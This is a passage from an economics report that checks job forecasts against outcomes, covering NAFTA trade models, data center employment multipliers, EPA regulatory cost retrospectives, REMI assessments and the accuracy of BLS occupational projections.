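Dixon and Rimmer objected that Kehoe's comparison did not isolate the effect of NAFTA. Brown, Deardorff and Stern had estimated only the difference the agreement would make, and many other things affected Mexican exports between 1988 and 1999. If exports would have risen by 60% without NAFTA, the forecast 50.8% gain from the agreement would imply a total rise of about 141% (1.6 × 1.508 = 2.41), almost exactly the actual 140.6%. If they would have risen by only 20% without it, the forecast was much too low. The actual rise alone is not enough to tell which case is true.

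The comparison across industries is harder to dismiss, because general growth would raise trade in most industries, so the differences between them would come largely from the tariff cuts. But in the USAGE test, trade in individual products was volatile even in ordinary times, which weakens the correlation as a test. Suppose NAFTA's true effects had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across industries, and changes unrelated to NAFTA had a standard deviation of 40. Even perfect predictions of NAFTA's effects would then have a correlation of only 0.24 with the actual changes. The slope *b* is a fairer test, because unrelated events make it less precise but don't push it away from 1 on average.

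Kehoe's finding that trade grew in products with little previous trade is also hard to attribute to a baseline error, because no tariff cut in the models could have produced that growth. Overall, the evidence suggests that the models understated NAFTA's effect on trade, though probably by less than the gap between 50.8% and 140.6%.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a forecast of job losses because total employment grew. Trade Partnership Worldwide forecast in 2018 that American tariffs on steel and aluminum would cause a net loss of 400,455 jobs. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which supports tariffs, called this "directionally wrong" in *Why Economic Forecasts of the Effects of Trade Action Are Consistently Wrong* because the country added 2.68 million jobs that year. But as with the Colorado forecast of 40,000 jobs, a forecast loss can be correct even when total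 employment grows.

Dixon and Rimmer suggest using a decomposition simulation, which divides the changes in a past period among their causes, to separate the effects of a trade agreement from those of changes in technology, tastes and world prices. Existing versions of this technique assume that trade policy doesn't change technology or tastes. That assumption could hide part of the policy's effect, since competition from imports may push firms to become more efficient.

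Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2025), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, offer a more direct method. They use instrumental variables, a statistical technique that isolates the changes in an outcome that come from an outside cause, in this case the policy. If a model is right, the gap between its predictions and the actual outcomes should be unrelated to how strongly the policy affected each industry or place. They illustrate the method with Fajgelbaum and colleagues' predictions of how the U.S.–China trade war would affect welfare.

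Tariffs suit this kind of test because they vary widely by product, so researchers can compare heavily and lightly affected industries. A state AI law that raises costs by an unknown amount in six sectors at once allows far fewer comparisons. A spread-out change such as AI adoption may suit the method better, if researchers can separate the effect of AI from the effects of whatever led some industries to adopt it sooner.

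## Do the jobs predicted from local projects, including data centers, appear?

Job forecasts for local projects are easier to check than those for trade agreements or AI laws, because economists can compare a county that gets a factory with one that doesn't. They have made such comparisons after plant openings, gas drilling and, more recently, data center construction. Some found far fewer jobs than a multiplier would predict, and a few found more.

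### Finding a fair comparison

Suppose a county has 100,000 jobs when a plant opens and 106,000 five years later, while similar counties without a plant go from 100,000 to 105,000. The plant's estimated effect is 1,000 jobs. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison counties from the change in the host county. It assumes that, without the plant, the host county would have grown at the same rate as the comparison counties.

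That assumption often fails, because companies prefer places that are already doing well. If the host county was growing by 2% a year before the plant arrived and the others by 1%, five years of that difference would look like a gain of about 5,300 jobs, even if the plant created none.

Greenstone and Moretti addressed this by comparing the winning counties with the losing bidders. The corporate real estate magazine *Site Selection* ran articles on "million dollar plants" that named the county each company chose and the one or two runners-up. A runner-up nearly got the plant, so it should resemble the winner more closely than an average county does.

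Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti (2008), in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers*, used the same design to study existing factories. Five years after a big plant opened, those in the winning county were 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. An input-output model can't produce this effect, because it holds each industry's inputs per unit of output fixed. The 12% isn't a jobs estimate, though, because a more productive factory needs fewer workers unless its sales grow enough.

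### Why a measured multiplier can be below one

Edmiston (2004), in *The Net Effects of Large Plant Locations and Expansions on County Employment*, looked at jobs directly, using projects in Georgia that each added more than 300 jobs. When a company new to the county opened a plant, the multiplier was much less than one, so the county gained fewer jobs than the plant created. When a company already in the county expanded, the multiplier averaged 2.0.

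If 400 people start work in a given industry, an input-output model predicts the same total number of jobs whether their employer is new or has been there for decades. The difference between the two cases may arise because established firms already buy from local suppliers, while newcomers often keep the suppliers they had elsewhere. The 2.0 could also be too high, because firms tend to expand when the local economy is growing anyway.

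Multipliers can fall below one because the plant competes with other local employers for workers and land. When few people in the county are unemployed, most of the 400 workers come from other local employers, some of which never fill the vacancies. The plant also pushes up wages, rents and land prices, which hurts local businesses that sell to the rest of the country and can't raise their own prices. Across American labor markets, measured multipliers are about a quarter lower than economic development officials usually assume, and they are higher where a smaller share of the population has a job. The higher multipliers in those places fit the theory, because the assumption of unlimited labor is most accurate where many people are looking for work.

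When workers commute from outside the county, local restaurants and shops get less business than forecast because commuters spend most of their pay at home. Workers who move in add more to local demand, but they also bid up housing costs. Research by Bartik and colleagues on hydraulic fracturing, which Bahar and Wright (2026) review in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that drilling raised employment, income and housing costs in the areas with shale gas.

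Clustering works in the other direction, because firms that share suppliers and specialized workers can attract one another, which adds jobs that no table of purchases includes. Bahar and Wright cite estimates by the economist Enrico Moretti that each new job in an industry selling outside the area brings about 1.6 more in local services, or around 2.5 more if the job is in high technology. These are multipliers of 2.6 and 3.5 in the terms used here. But Moretti measured the growth of whole industries in cities, and an industry that grows for decades has much more time to attract others than a single new plant does.

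### What the data center forecasts count

Data centers are now the main way AI enters input-output studies, and the most widely quoted estimate comes from Virginia. The legislature's audit commission, JLARC, hired University of Virginia economists to run IMPLAN on the industry's average annual spending from fiscal year 2021 to 2023. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) put the total at about 74,000 jobs.

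| Jobs per year | Building and equipping | Operating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 35,110 | 4,373 |
| Indirect | 9,945 | 6,615 |
| Induced | 13,992 | 3,830 |
| Total | 59,047 | 14,817 |
| Multiplier | 1.7 | 3.4 |

The 59,047 figure is in job-years, and employment stays at that level only if companies keep building at the same pace. About 1,500 people work on a typical site at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months per building. A finished building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers. JLARC itself warned that the industry would have to keep growing to support the same number of jobs, but people who cite the figure rarely mention the warning. George Mason University's policy brief *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) calls jobs "the most misused number in the debate".

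JLARC's consultants made several choices that an industry study could easily have made differently. Companies spent about $20 billion a year on buildings, land and equipment, but the consultants entered only $7.9 billion into their model. They left out land, counted all construction work as local, and assumed that a quarter of the spending on computers and other equipment stayed in Virginia. The last assumption is the weakest because the state has no major server manufacturers, and about 7,000 of the 35,110 direct jobs depend on it.

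They also changed the spending pattern that IMPLAN assumes for data centers. IMPLAN has no separate industry for data centers and places them in "data processing, hosting, and related services", which includes software and document scanning. In IMPLAN's data, that industry spends less than 1% of its revenue on electricity, while data center operators told JLARC that electricity was about 40% of their operating costs. Setting electricity's share to 40% in the model lowered the operating multiplier by about a fifth. Without this change, the operating total would have been about 18,500 instead of 14,800.

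Even the corrected multiplier of 3.4 depends partly on which workers count as direct. About half of the people who work full-time in data centers are contractors, such as electricians and security guards, so the consultants halved the reported headcount and counted the contractors as indirect. If all of these workers counted as direct, there would be about 8,700 direct jobs and the multiplier would be 1.7. Both definitions are valid, but a county official who multiplies all 50 workers in a building by 3.4 gets 170 jobs, while the model implies about 85 for the whole state.

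Mangum Economics used a similar method for a Virginia technology association and estimated 78,140 jobs in 2023, almost the same total as JLARC's. According to the press release, *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*, the industry had 12,140 operating jobs, each supporting 3.5 more elsewhere in the state. Operations would then account for about 54,600 jobs, or 70% of the total, compared with 20% in JLARC's estimate. The two totals are close only because Mangum estimates far more permanent jobs and far fewer construction jobs, so their closeness is not evidence that either is right.

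The choice of industry code matters even more nationally. The accounting firm PwC estimated that American data centers directly employed 603,000 people in 2023 and supported 4.7 million jobs. Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against data centers, objects that PwC counted everyone in the data processing industry. The group is partisan, but JLARC's finding that only 15% of Virginia's jobs in that industry were in data centers in 2016 supports the objection. PwC also ranked Virginia ninth for data center employment, which looks odd because Virginia has the most data center capacity of any state.

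The consulting arm of Brazil's Getulio Vargas Foundation used an input-output table to estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data center would generate 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the work, according to *Data Centers* (2026). The headline of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) gives a figure of 5,200 jobs for one facility without separating construction from operation, so a reader can't tell from it how many jobs would remain after construction.

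### What happened after data centers opened

The least favorable evidence is from Texas, where a public register of tax incentives shows when data centers arrived. Another paper called *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) compared employment across the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. Construction employment grew faster for a short time. Employment in information and in professional and technical services showed no significant gain, apart from a brief rise before the data centers began operating.

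In an earlier version of the analysis, *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks estimated that each new data center added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building construction. The estimate for data processing was 153 jobs, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the wider information sector showed no gain. Hicks suspects that some of the new data center jobs replaced jobs in telecommunications, and that in other cases the same people were counted under a different industry code.

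Hicks compared these results with an input-output study of data centers in Nebraska, which had predicted 154 construction jobs a year and 37 operating jobs per data center. These predictions are close to what happened in the industries concerned. If the model was wrong, it was because it left out losses in other industries.

The Texas result doesn't rule out a small permanent gain. In a county with 50,000 jobs, 37 more is an increase of 0.07%, too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in hiring. The study is much better evidence against large gains, because it would probably have detected them if a typical data center brought thousands of lasting jobs to its county.

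Some national studies do find gains that large. Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, leaving out established hubs. They compared each county with a weighted mix of other counties whose combined employment had followed the same path beforehand, a method called synthetic control. They reported in May 2026 that private employment was 4% to 5% higher than in the comparison mix six years after the first data center, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector.

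A campus typically has 50 to 200 operations staff, so 4,400 jobs would require either several campuses or very large effects on other businesses. About half of the counties later got more data centers. But the counties may also have been heading for faster growth that their past employment didn't reveal.

Bahar and Wright later compared the places where data centers opened with places where companies had announced and then canceled projects, 52 in all, much as Greenstone and Moretti had used losing bidders. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, which summarizes the revised results, reports that employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications over the first decade. Because these industries employed few people to begin with, the increases come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. The closest earlier estimate is the 500 information-sector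 jobs, since the 4,400 covered all industries. The earlier 3% rise in wages disappeared, and home prices, which had shown no significant change, rose by 2% to 5%.

The revised estimates are probably more reliable, because the canceled sites had usually passed the same tests for power, land and fiber-optic connections as the sites where data centers were built. But the estimates rest on only 52 cancellations. If companies canceled because the local economy was weakening, the comparison would overstate the benefits of data centers.

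Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to long-haul fiber lines and its share of the country's urban college graduates in 1980, combined with the growth of data centers abroad. This removes the effect of recent local conditions on where companies built. A roughly 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue (one log unit) raised county employment by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020. The figure was 3.8% when they left out data-processing workers, so nearly all of the extra jobs were in other industries.

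That result would strongly support large multipliers if it held up. But places with many graduates in 1980 also attracted software firms, hospitals and universities, and would probably have grown faster even without data centers. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only within the same state, the employment gain fell to 2.6%, and the margin of error included zero. In a later version, they replaced the graduate measure with one based on terrain and access points to the fiber network, and again found lasting employment gains. The new measure did not predict county growth before the data center boom, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

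Location may explain part of the disagreement. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng studied how data center openings affect local jobs, wages, business activity and electricity prices. According to Georgia Tech, where Yue teaches, they found that whether a community gains much depends largely on where it is. A national average may therefore be a poor guide to the effects in any one county.

An MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023 found about 2.74 additional local jobs per megawatt after three to five years, as Corbett (2026) reports in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*. At that rate, a 100-megawatt facility adds about 270 local jobs, compared with the 1,860 permanent jobs in the Brazilian forecast. Part of this gap may come from a difference in which jobs are counted, because the Brazilian figure may include suppliers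 anywhere in the country.

The MIT researchers also found that most of the jobs were in warehousing, transportation, and professional and technical services, with little change in shops and restaurants. Input-output models place many of their induced jobs, the ones that come from household spending, in shops and restaurants. This is a reason to trust a multiplier that excludes household spending more than one that includes it. Induced jobs make up about a quarter of the operating jobs in JLARC's estimate.

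### The case for the multipliers

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that multipliers are meant to measure gross rather than net gains. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the output of IMPLAN and JEDI, a similar tool, as gross impacts. On this reading, JLARC's 74,000 is the number of jobs that depended on data center spending, and it would be correct even if all those workers could have found other jobs. The number is useful to a training college or a union. JLARC reports that one electricians' union in Northern Virginia raised its apprentice intake from 300 to 500 per course to meet demand.

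A second argument is that county studies look at too small an area. JLARC's consultants modeled Northern Virginia and the rest of the state separately and got construction-phase totals of 40,790 and 9,451 jobs. The sum is about 8,800 below the statewide figure because each regional model omits purchases from the other region. A county comparison leaves out even more. If a Richmond company supplies steel to a site in Loudoun County, the steelworkers' jobs don't count as a gain for Loudoun, and if Richmond is in the comparison group, those jobs reduce the measured effect. Bahar and Wright looked for such spillovers in their May version and found small, weakly positive effects in neighboring counties.

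They also found that information-sector employment rose 43% in counties that hosted only the big cloud companies' own campuses, but did not rise in counties with colocation centers, which rent space to other firms. The cloud companies seem to bring fiber contractors and network operations centers with them. A standard input-output model assumes the same mix of inputs for both kinds of data center, so its job forecast could be too low for cloud campuses and too high for colocation centers.

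These arguments support a careful multiplier better than they support most published totals. JLARC's method implies about 85 permanent jobs per building statewide. That is compatible with the revised Brookings results, which imply 100 to 200 jobs in two industries in a typical county that may have several buildings. The large discrepancies come from counting a whole industry as data centers, adding construction job-years to permanent jobs, or using a gross figure to justify a tax break. The last matters because Virginia's sales tax exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, and only jobs that would not exist without a subsidy help justify it.

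JLARC's consultants estimated that the state could have supported about 5,100 jobs by spending the exemption money itself, an average of $573 million a year in the period they studied. Subtracting those jobs lowers the total from 74,000 to 69,000. But the consultants assumed that none of the data centers would have come without the exemption, and they used the same model, which assumes an unlimited supply of electricians, for both estimates.

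### Where the evidence runs out

The evidence is weakest for Northern Virginia, which has the most data centers. Bahar and Wright excluded it because no other counties are comparable, given its early start and its closeness to internet exchanges and federal agencies. JLARC's estimate of 74,000 jobs is therefore likely to remain without a direct check.

The evidence is also weak for the newest facilities. The data end in 2020 for Alvarez and colleagues, in 2023 for the MIT study, and in 2024 for the Texas study and for Bahar and Wright. Most AI campuses of several hundred megawatts opened later or are still under construction. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) used a multiplier model to forecast the effects of one such site, in Abilene, Texas. None of these studies could have measured its permanent jobs. Older data centers may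 be a poor guide to such sites. Construction crews will be larger, but Hicks and colleagues suggest that training AI models doesn't require being near customers, which would make other technology firms less likely to follow.

The largest claim made for data centers is that they make jobs possible elsewhere, but nobody has measured this effect. *Data Centers* argues that judging a facility by the number of people who work there is misleading, because its purpose is to supply computing to the rest of the economy. That is true, but some of that computing runs software that does work people used to do. Input-output studies of data centers count neither the jobs that depend on the computing nor the jobs it replaces.

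## Were job forecasts for earlier regulations borne out?

For most regulations, nobody has checked whether the job forecasts were right. Economists have compared the predicted costs of some environmental rules with what companies spent, and they have measured employment at the plants those rules covered. They have much less often compared a published jobs forecast for a rule with an estimate of the jobs that rule added or removed. There is therefore separate evidence on the costs that analysts enter into the models, on the models themselves and on jobs.

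### From a compliance cost to a jobs figure

To estimate a rule's effects, analysts at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) start with an engineering analysis. They list the ways a plant could comply, estimate what each would cost to install and run, and identify the cheapest combination. They then use a model of the affected market to estimate how far prices would rise and sales would fall.

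Regulation changes employment in two main ways. Higher prices reduce sales, so the industry needs fewer workers. But complying also takes work, both at the plant and at the companies that make the required equipment.

Suppose a rule requires an industry with $10 billion in sales and 20,000 workers to install filters costing $200 million. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, the filters cost about $19 million a year, and running them costs another $31 million. Together these add 0.5% to the industry's costs, and firms pass the increase on to customers. Running the filters takes 90 people, and building them takes 500 people for two years.

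| Change in jobs | Demand elasticity of 0.8 | Demand elasticity of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost sales | −80 | −200 |
| Running the filters | +90 | +90 |
| Lasting total | +10 | −110 |
| Building the filters (two years only) | +500 | +500 |

An advocate could truthfully say that this rule creates 500 construction jobs, which is a gross figure, and an opponent could truthfully say that it eliminates 200 jobs. The higher elasticity is more realistic when the rule covers only one state.

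In 2011 the EPA estimated that its limits on mercury from power plants would support 46,000 short-term construction jobs and 8,000 long-term jobs at utilities.

The EPA has also predicted job effects using an estimate from Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih's *Jobs versus the Environment* (2002), which studied pulp and paper, plastics, oil refining and steel. They estimated that each extra $1 million of environmental spending added 1.5 jobs in the industry, with a standard error of 2.2. For the invented rule, ignoring inflation, that gives 75 more jobs, with a 95% range from about 140 lost to 290 gained. The study is good evidence against large losses in those four industries, but it doesn't show whether a given rule would add or remove jobs.

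### What the EPA's advisers concluded

The EPA Science Advisory Board's *SAB Advice on the Use of Economy-Wide Models* (2017) gives an outside panel's conclusions on whether models of the whole economy could improve this procedure. The panel preferred CGE models for estimating the total cost of a rule, as a supplement to the agency's existing methods, but was much more cautious about estimating employment effects.

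The panel advised against reporting the results of full-employment models as "job equivalents" and recommended treating them as descriptions of the long run, after the labor market has adjusted. A model might show employment falling in coal mining and rising in information technology, but it would leave out the difficulty of retraining and moving the miners.

The panel considered several ways to relax the full-employment assumption. Models in which workers must search for jobs looked promising, including one by Hafstead and panel member Williams. But these models covered only frictional unemployment, which arises while people are between jobs, and not structural unemployment, in which workers' skills don't match what employers want. The panel made modeling structural unemployment a long-term research goal, particularly for regions. This gap matters for AI because a technology that replaces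 particular skills could cause structural unemployment.

The panel judged input-output models less favorably, finding that their assumptions usually push estimates toward large impacts. It thought they might be suitable only for small effects in the very short run. The panel noted that studies had found REMI forecasts well. But users can't change REMI's internal equations, and the panel found it hard to judge whether the model's economics were coherent. It concluded that REMI "runs afoul of information quality standards".

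The panel also argued that reproducing history is not a suitable test of a CGE model, because too many unrelated events affect the economy. That objection is weaker for studies that use a comparison group, and the panel itself recommended systematically measuring the changes that models predict.

### What happened to employment under air quality rules

Under the Clean Air Act, counties that exceed national pollution limits ("nonattainment" counties) must regulate their polluting plants more strictly than other counties do. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), Greenstone compared polluting and cleaner industries in both kinds of county, using 1.75 million observations of manufacturing plants. Between 1972 and 1987, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties.

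This estimate compares counties, so it doesn't measure how many jobs the country lost. If a firm moves 100 jobs from a nonattainment county to a cleaner one, the gap in employment between the two grows by 200, while national employment stays the same. The estimate does support one feature of REMI, that stricter rules in one place shift some production elsewhere.

Walker's *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (2013) followed individual workers after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act extended strict regulation to more plants. Over the following years, the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost a total of about 20% of one year's pay. Nearly all of the loss fell on people who left their employer. A model in which workers move instantly to equally good jobs would miss these losses, even if it correctly predicted that total employment would recover.

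The Los Angeles area had some of the strictest local air rules in the country. Berman and Bui's *Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand* (2001) compared manufacturing plants covered by those rules with similar plants elsewhere and found no substantial job losses. One likely reason is that the rules fell mostly on industries such as oil refining, which employ few people for the amount they produce. A model that applies the same percentage cost increase to a refinery and a furniture maker would need very different ratios of jobs to output for each, and an error in either ratio would affect the forecast.

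Studies that compare plants in more and less strictly regulated places can miss effects on suppliers and customers. A working paper, EPA (2017), contrasted such studies with economy-wide models. In the models, the rules had substantial effects in particular industries, including some that they did not cover directly. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from spillovers that the plant studies missed, and how much from the models' assumptions.

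### Were the cost estimates right?

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviews 28 studies of what companies did and spent under 13 major EPA rules. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

| Rule | What the EPA expected | What happened | Cost compared with forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
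| Car-painting emissions | Most plants install equipment to treat exhaust | Companies switched to cleaner paints | Lower |
| Air and water pollution from pulp mills | Mills install new controls | Some mills made less bleached paper | Capital cost about 55% lower |
| Particulates from pulp mills | Every unit meets its own limit | About a quarter of mills used a mill-wide limit | Capital cost about 25% lower at those mills |
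| Vehicle inspections in Arizona | Repairs last and save fuel | Repairs were less durable and saved less fuel | Higher |
| Renewable fuels | Ethanol much cheaper than gasoline, with large supplies from grasses and farm waste | Prices stayed close, and the new supplies did not arrive | Higher |

How companies comply also affects the kinds of jobs involved. A forecast for the car-painting rule would have included jobs making, installing and running exhaust equipment, but many of those jobs would never have existed. Some pulp mills reduced the cost of compliance by changing what they sold. An employer covered by an AI law could similarly stop using AI for hiring, an option that an estimate based on audit costs would leave out.

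Whether an estimate is too high or too low seems to depend partly on which technology the analyst assumes. The EPA often bases its estimates on equipment that companies already use, so actual costs are lower when something cheaper appears. Its estimate for arsenic in drinking water left out an iron-based filter that was still in pilot tests, which many water systems later used. Its renewable fuel estimate instead assumed that an unproven technology would soon be cheap. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports that in 2013, fuel credit prices, an upper bound on the rule's effect on fuel prices, exceeded the EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%.

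Morgenstern counted 10 overestimates of cost, two underestimates and no estimates accurate to within about 25%. Nine of the ten overestimates come from just two programs: the Energy Department's efficiency standards for five household appliances, and a loan program for water treatment in four states. The count is therefore weaker evidence of a general lean toward overestimates than it appears. Fraas and colleagues could judge total costs for only three rules. The EPA had probably overestimated two of them and was about right on the other. For costs per plant or per unit, they found four likely overestimates and two likely underestimates, and they declined to draw a general conclusion.

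The two reviews reach different conclusions from the same study of the second phase of the EPA's sulfur dioxide trading program. Fraas and colleagues class the agency's unit cost estimates as probably too high, while Morgenstern classes its cost estimates as too low. The number of overestimates and underestimates in a review depends on what the reviewer compares, so a small majority of either is weak evidence.

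One plausible reason for a modest lean toward overestimates is that companies have good reason to complain when an agency underestimates their costs, and much less reason to point out an overestimate, as Fraas and colleagues report from earlier work. But the Associated General Contractors of America, an industry group, wrote in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that in its experience the EPA consistently underestimates costs. The group was responding to early EPA case studies that pointed to overestimates.

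For a small cost increase, the job loss that REMI or a CGE model forecasts is roughly proportional to the cost. If a rule costs 55% less than the analyst entered, the forecast loss is more than twice as large as it should be, even if the model is perfect. The forecast of jobs created by compliance work would also be too high, so the error in the net job figure could be larger or smaller.

### REMI at the South Coast district

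The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. State law requires it to report the effects that significant new rules would have on employment, and it has used REMI to do so since 1990, according to South Coast AQMD's *The REMI Model*.

Job forecasts depend heavily on the assumptions the user chooses. REMI's *Socioeconomic Assessment for Proposed Amended Rule 1143*, which covers a rule on paint thinners, describes two scenarios that differ in who would bear the cost, including one that assigned it to consumers. When consumers pay, they spend less at many other local businesses, while costs that producers absorb fall on a few industries. The district used the two results as a range.

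Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent a year evaluating the program in 1992. According to the South Coast AQMD, they found its methods ahead of those at most other agencies but advised it to try alternatives to its usual approach. Cassing and Giarratani also evaluated REMI for the district that year, and the EPA panel cited their study and one other in finding that the model forecasts well. A good forecast of the regional economy is useful evidence about the baseline but weaker evidence about the effect of a rule, which is usually far smaller than the ordinary year-to-year changes in employment.

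The district later commissioned another outside review, Abt Associates' *Review of the SCAQMD Socioeconomic Assessments* (2014), which examined assessments from the district and 16 other agencies and drew on interviews with business, environmental and local government representatives. The consultants found the district's work broader and deeper than most and supported its continued use of REMI. But the published descriptions of the REMI runs left out details needed to judge the runs. Most assessments also gave single figures without testing other assumptions.

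Abt Associates also questioned how the district entered the benefits of cleaner air. When air quality improves, the district raises the constant in REMI's migration equation that represents the area's attractiveness. An analyst might treat cleaner air as equivalent to a 0.1% pay increase. More people then move into the region in the model, which adds workers and customers. The consultants wanted the size of this adjustment to reflect how clean the air already was and everything else that attracts people to the region. If the adjustment is too large, a rule that raises business costs could appear to create jobs because the model adds too many new residents.

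Some of Abt Associates' interviewees thought REMI was unsuitable for industries made up of small businesses, and many doubted that an agency could assess its own rules impartially. Abt recommended adding detailed models of the most affected industries and a separate analysis of small businesses. It judged the assessments on transparency, choice of methods, breadth, completeness, use of evidence and presentation, none of which involved comparing an old jobs forecast with later employment.

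Outside events would complicate a comparison of forecast and actual job effects. South Coast AQMD (2016) noted that the version of REMI it used for its 2016 air quality plan covered only the four counties. State and federal rules taking effect at the same time would also raise costs elsewhere in California and beyond, which could weaken or strengthen the forecast effects.

### Who checks California's forecasts

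California extended this kind of analysis to all state agencies with a 2011 law, Senate Bill 617. An agency must prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment when it expects a rule to have an economic impact of more than $50 million, according to the California Department of Finance's *Major Regulations*. The assessment of automated decision rules that predicted 98,000 fewer jobs was one of these. The Department of Finance comments on how well each assessment follows the department's rules for preparing them, and its *Major Regulations SRIAs and Calendar* has columns for those comments and the agencies' replies.

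The law also requires later reviews of whether agencies followed the rules. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the Department of Finance and the Office of Administrative Law must review submitted assessments "from time to time" for adherence to the rules, and one report to the legislature on the same subject was due in November 2015. Neither review covers whether the forecast job gains or losses occurred, so a careful, well-documented forecast could be wrong by a factor of five without the process revealing it.

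Fraas and colleagues recommend that when agencies adopt a rule, they plan a later study of its effects, including which outcomes to measure and what data to collect. Without such a plan, researchers can study only the rules for which good data happen to exist. That is one reason so much of the evidence concerns power plants, which report their operations in detail to federal agencies.

### A case in which the cost was easier to predict

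Minimum wages make it easier to separate errors in the estimated cost from errors in the model, because surveys show how many people earn less than the new minimum and by how much. Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, in January 2015. In *Der flächendeckende Mindestlohn* (2014), the economists Knabe, Schöb and Thum forecast that it would eliminate 425,000 to 910,000 jobs, depending on assumptions about how the labor market works, including employers' power to set pay.

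In *Employment Effects of the New German Minimum Wage* (2020), Bossler and Gerner compared workplaces that had to raise pay with workplaces that did not. They estimated that the minimum wage reduced employment in the affected workplaces by about 1.7%, or roughly 45,000 to 68,000 jobs. In *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage* (2022), Dustmann and colleagues used records of individual workers and found that the minimum wage raised pay without lowering employment. Some workers moved to larger or better-paying firms. The lowest forecast of job losses was more than six times the highest of these estimates.

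Part of the gap may be due to employers who didn't comply, which made the actual cost smaller than full compliance would have. But most of it probably came from the forecasters' assumption about how employers respond to higher wages. Bossler and Gerner's results imply that employers cut jobs by only 0.2% to 0.4% for each 1% increase in pay. The forecasters used a simpler model than REMI or a CGE model, without supply chains or migration, so the size of their error doesn't carry over to those models. Those models do share the source of the error, because they also need an assumption about how strongly employers respond to costs.

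For environmental rules, the documented errors are mostly in the cost estimates, partly because that is where researchers have looked. Those estimates lean slightly toward being too high, though this is uncertain. Measuring the model's own error would require rerunning an old forecast with the costs companies actually paid and comparing the result with a study of the jobs affected.

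## Did models foresee the job effects of earlier technologies?

Analysts have much less to start from when they forecast the effects of a new technology than when they forecast those of a pollution rule or a minimum wage, whose cost they can at least estimate. The longest record of such forecasts comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which projects employment in hundreds of occupations about a decade ahead and later checks the projections against what happened. The bureau uses an input-output model, so its record is also relevant to regional forecasts. Economists have also studied broadband and industrial robots closely enough to show what a model would have had to get right.

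### How the bureau projects occupations

According to BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, the bureau first projects the labor force from population forecasts. It then runs a model of the whole economy that assumes full employment in the final year, and divides the resulting GDP among products. An input-output model converts purchases of those products into output for each industry:

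*g* = *D*(*I* − *BD*)⁻¹ *e*

Here *e* is the list of final purchases by product, *B* is the recipe table, *D* shows which industries make each product, and *g* is output by industry. The method is the same as in the software example, except that *D* allows for industries that make several kinds of product.

The next step projects industry employment and accounts for technology mainly through a trend over time. If an industry has needed 2% fewer hours per unit of output each year, the equation continues that decline unless an analyst overrides it. In the last step, economists judge how each industry's mix of occupations, called its staffing pattern, will change. They read research, interview experts and consider questions such as whether machines or another occupation will take over a task.

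These judgments can move projected jobs between occupations and industries, but they can't reduce the national total, which depends on the labor force. Suppose insurers employ 1,000 people, 200 of them clerks, and an economist expects software to cut the clerks' share from 20% to 15%. The shares must add up to 100%, so the 50 jobs move to the insurers' other occupations. If the economist instead lowers projected employment in the insurance industry, other industries have to make up the difference.

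### What the bureau missed

Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, checked 338 occupations and found that the projections missed actual employment by 23.2% on average. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, found an average error of 31.4%, or 17.6% when larger occupations count for more. A new classification of occupations inflated the 1996–2006 errors. For example, it defined managers more narrowly, so several kinds of manager seemed to disappear.

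In the earlier period, the bureau correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink roughly 70% of the time. But 232 of the 338 occupations grew, so predicting growth for every occupation would have been right 69% of the time. The bureau predicted only 32 of the 106 declines.

| Occupation | 1988–2000, projected | 1988–2000, actual | 1996–2006, projected | 1996–2006, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
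| Travel agents | +54% | −6% | +24% | −29% |
| Word processors and typists | −6% | −51% | −15% | −73% |
| Data entry keyers | −6% | +4% | +6% | −28% |
| Hand packers | −12% | +61% | +23% | −15% |
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | +13% | −2% | −3% | +24% |
| Bank tellers | +5% | +6% | +1% | +11% |

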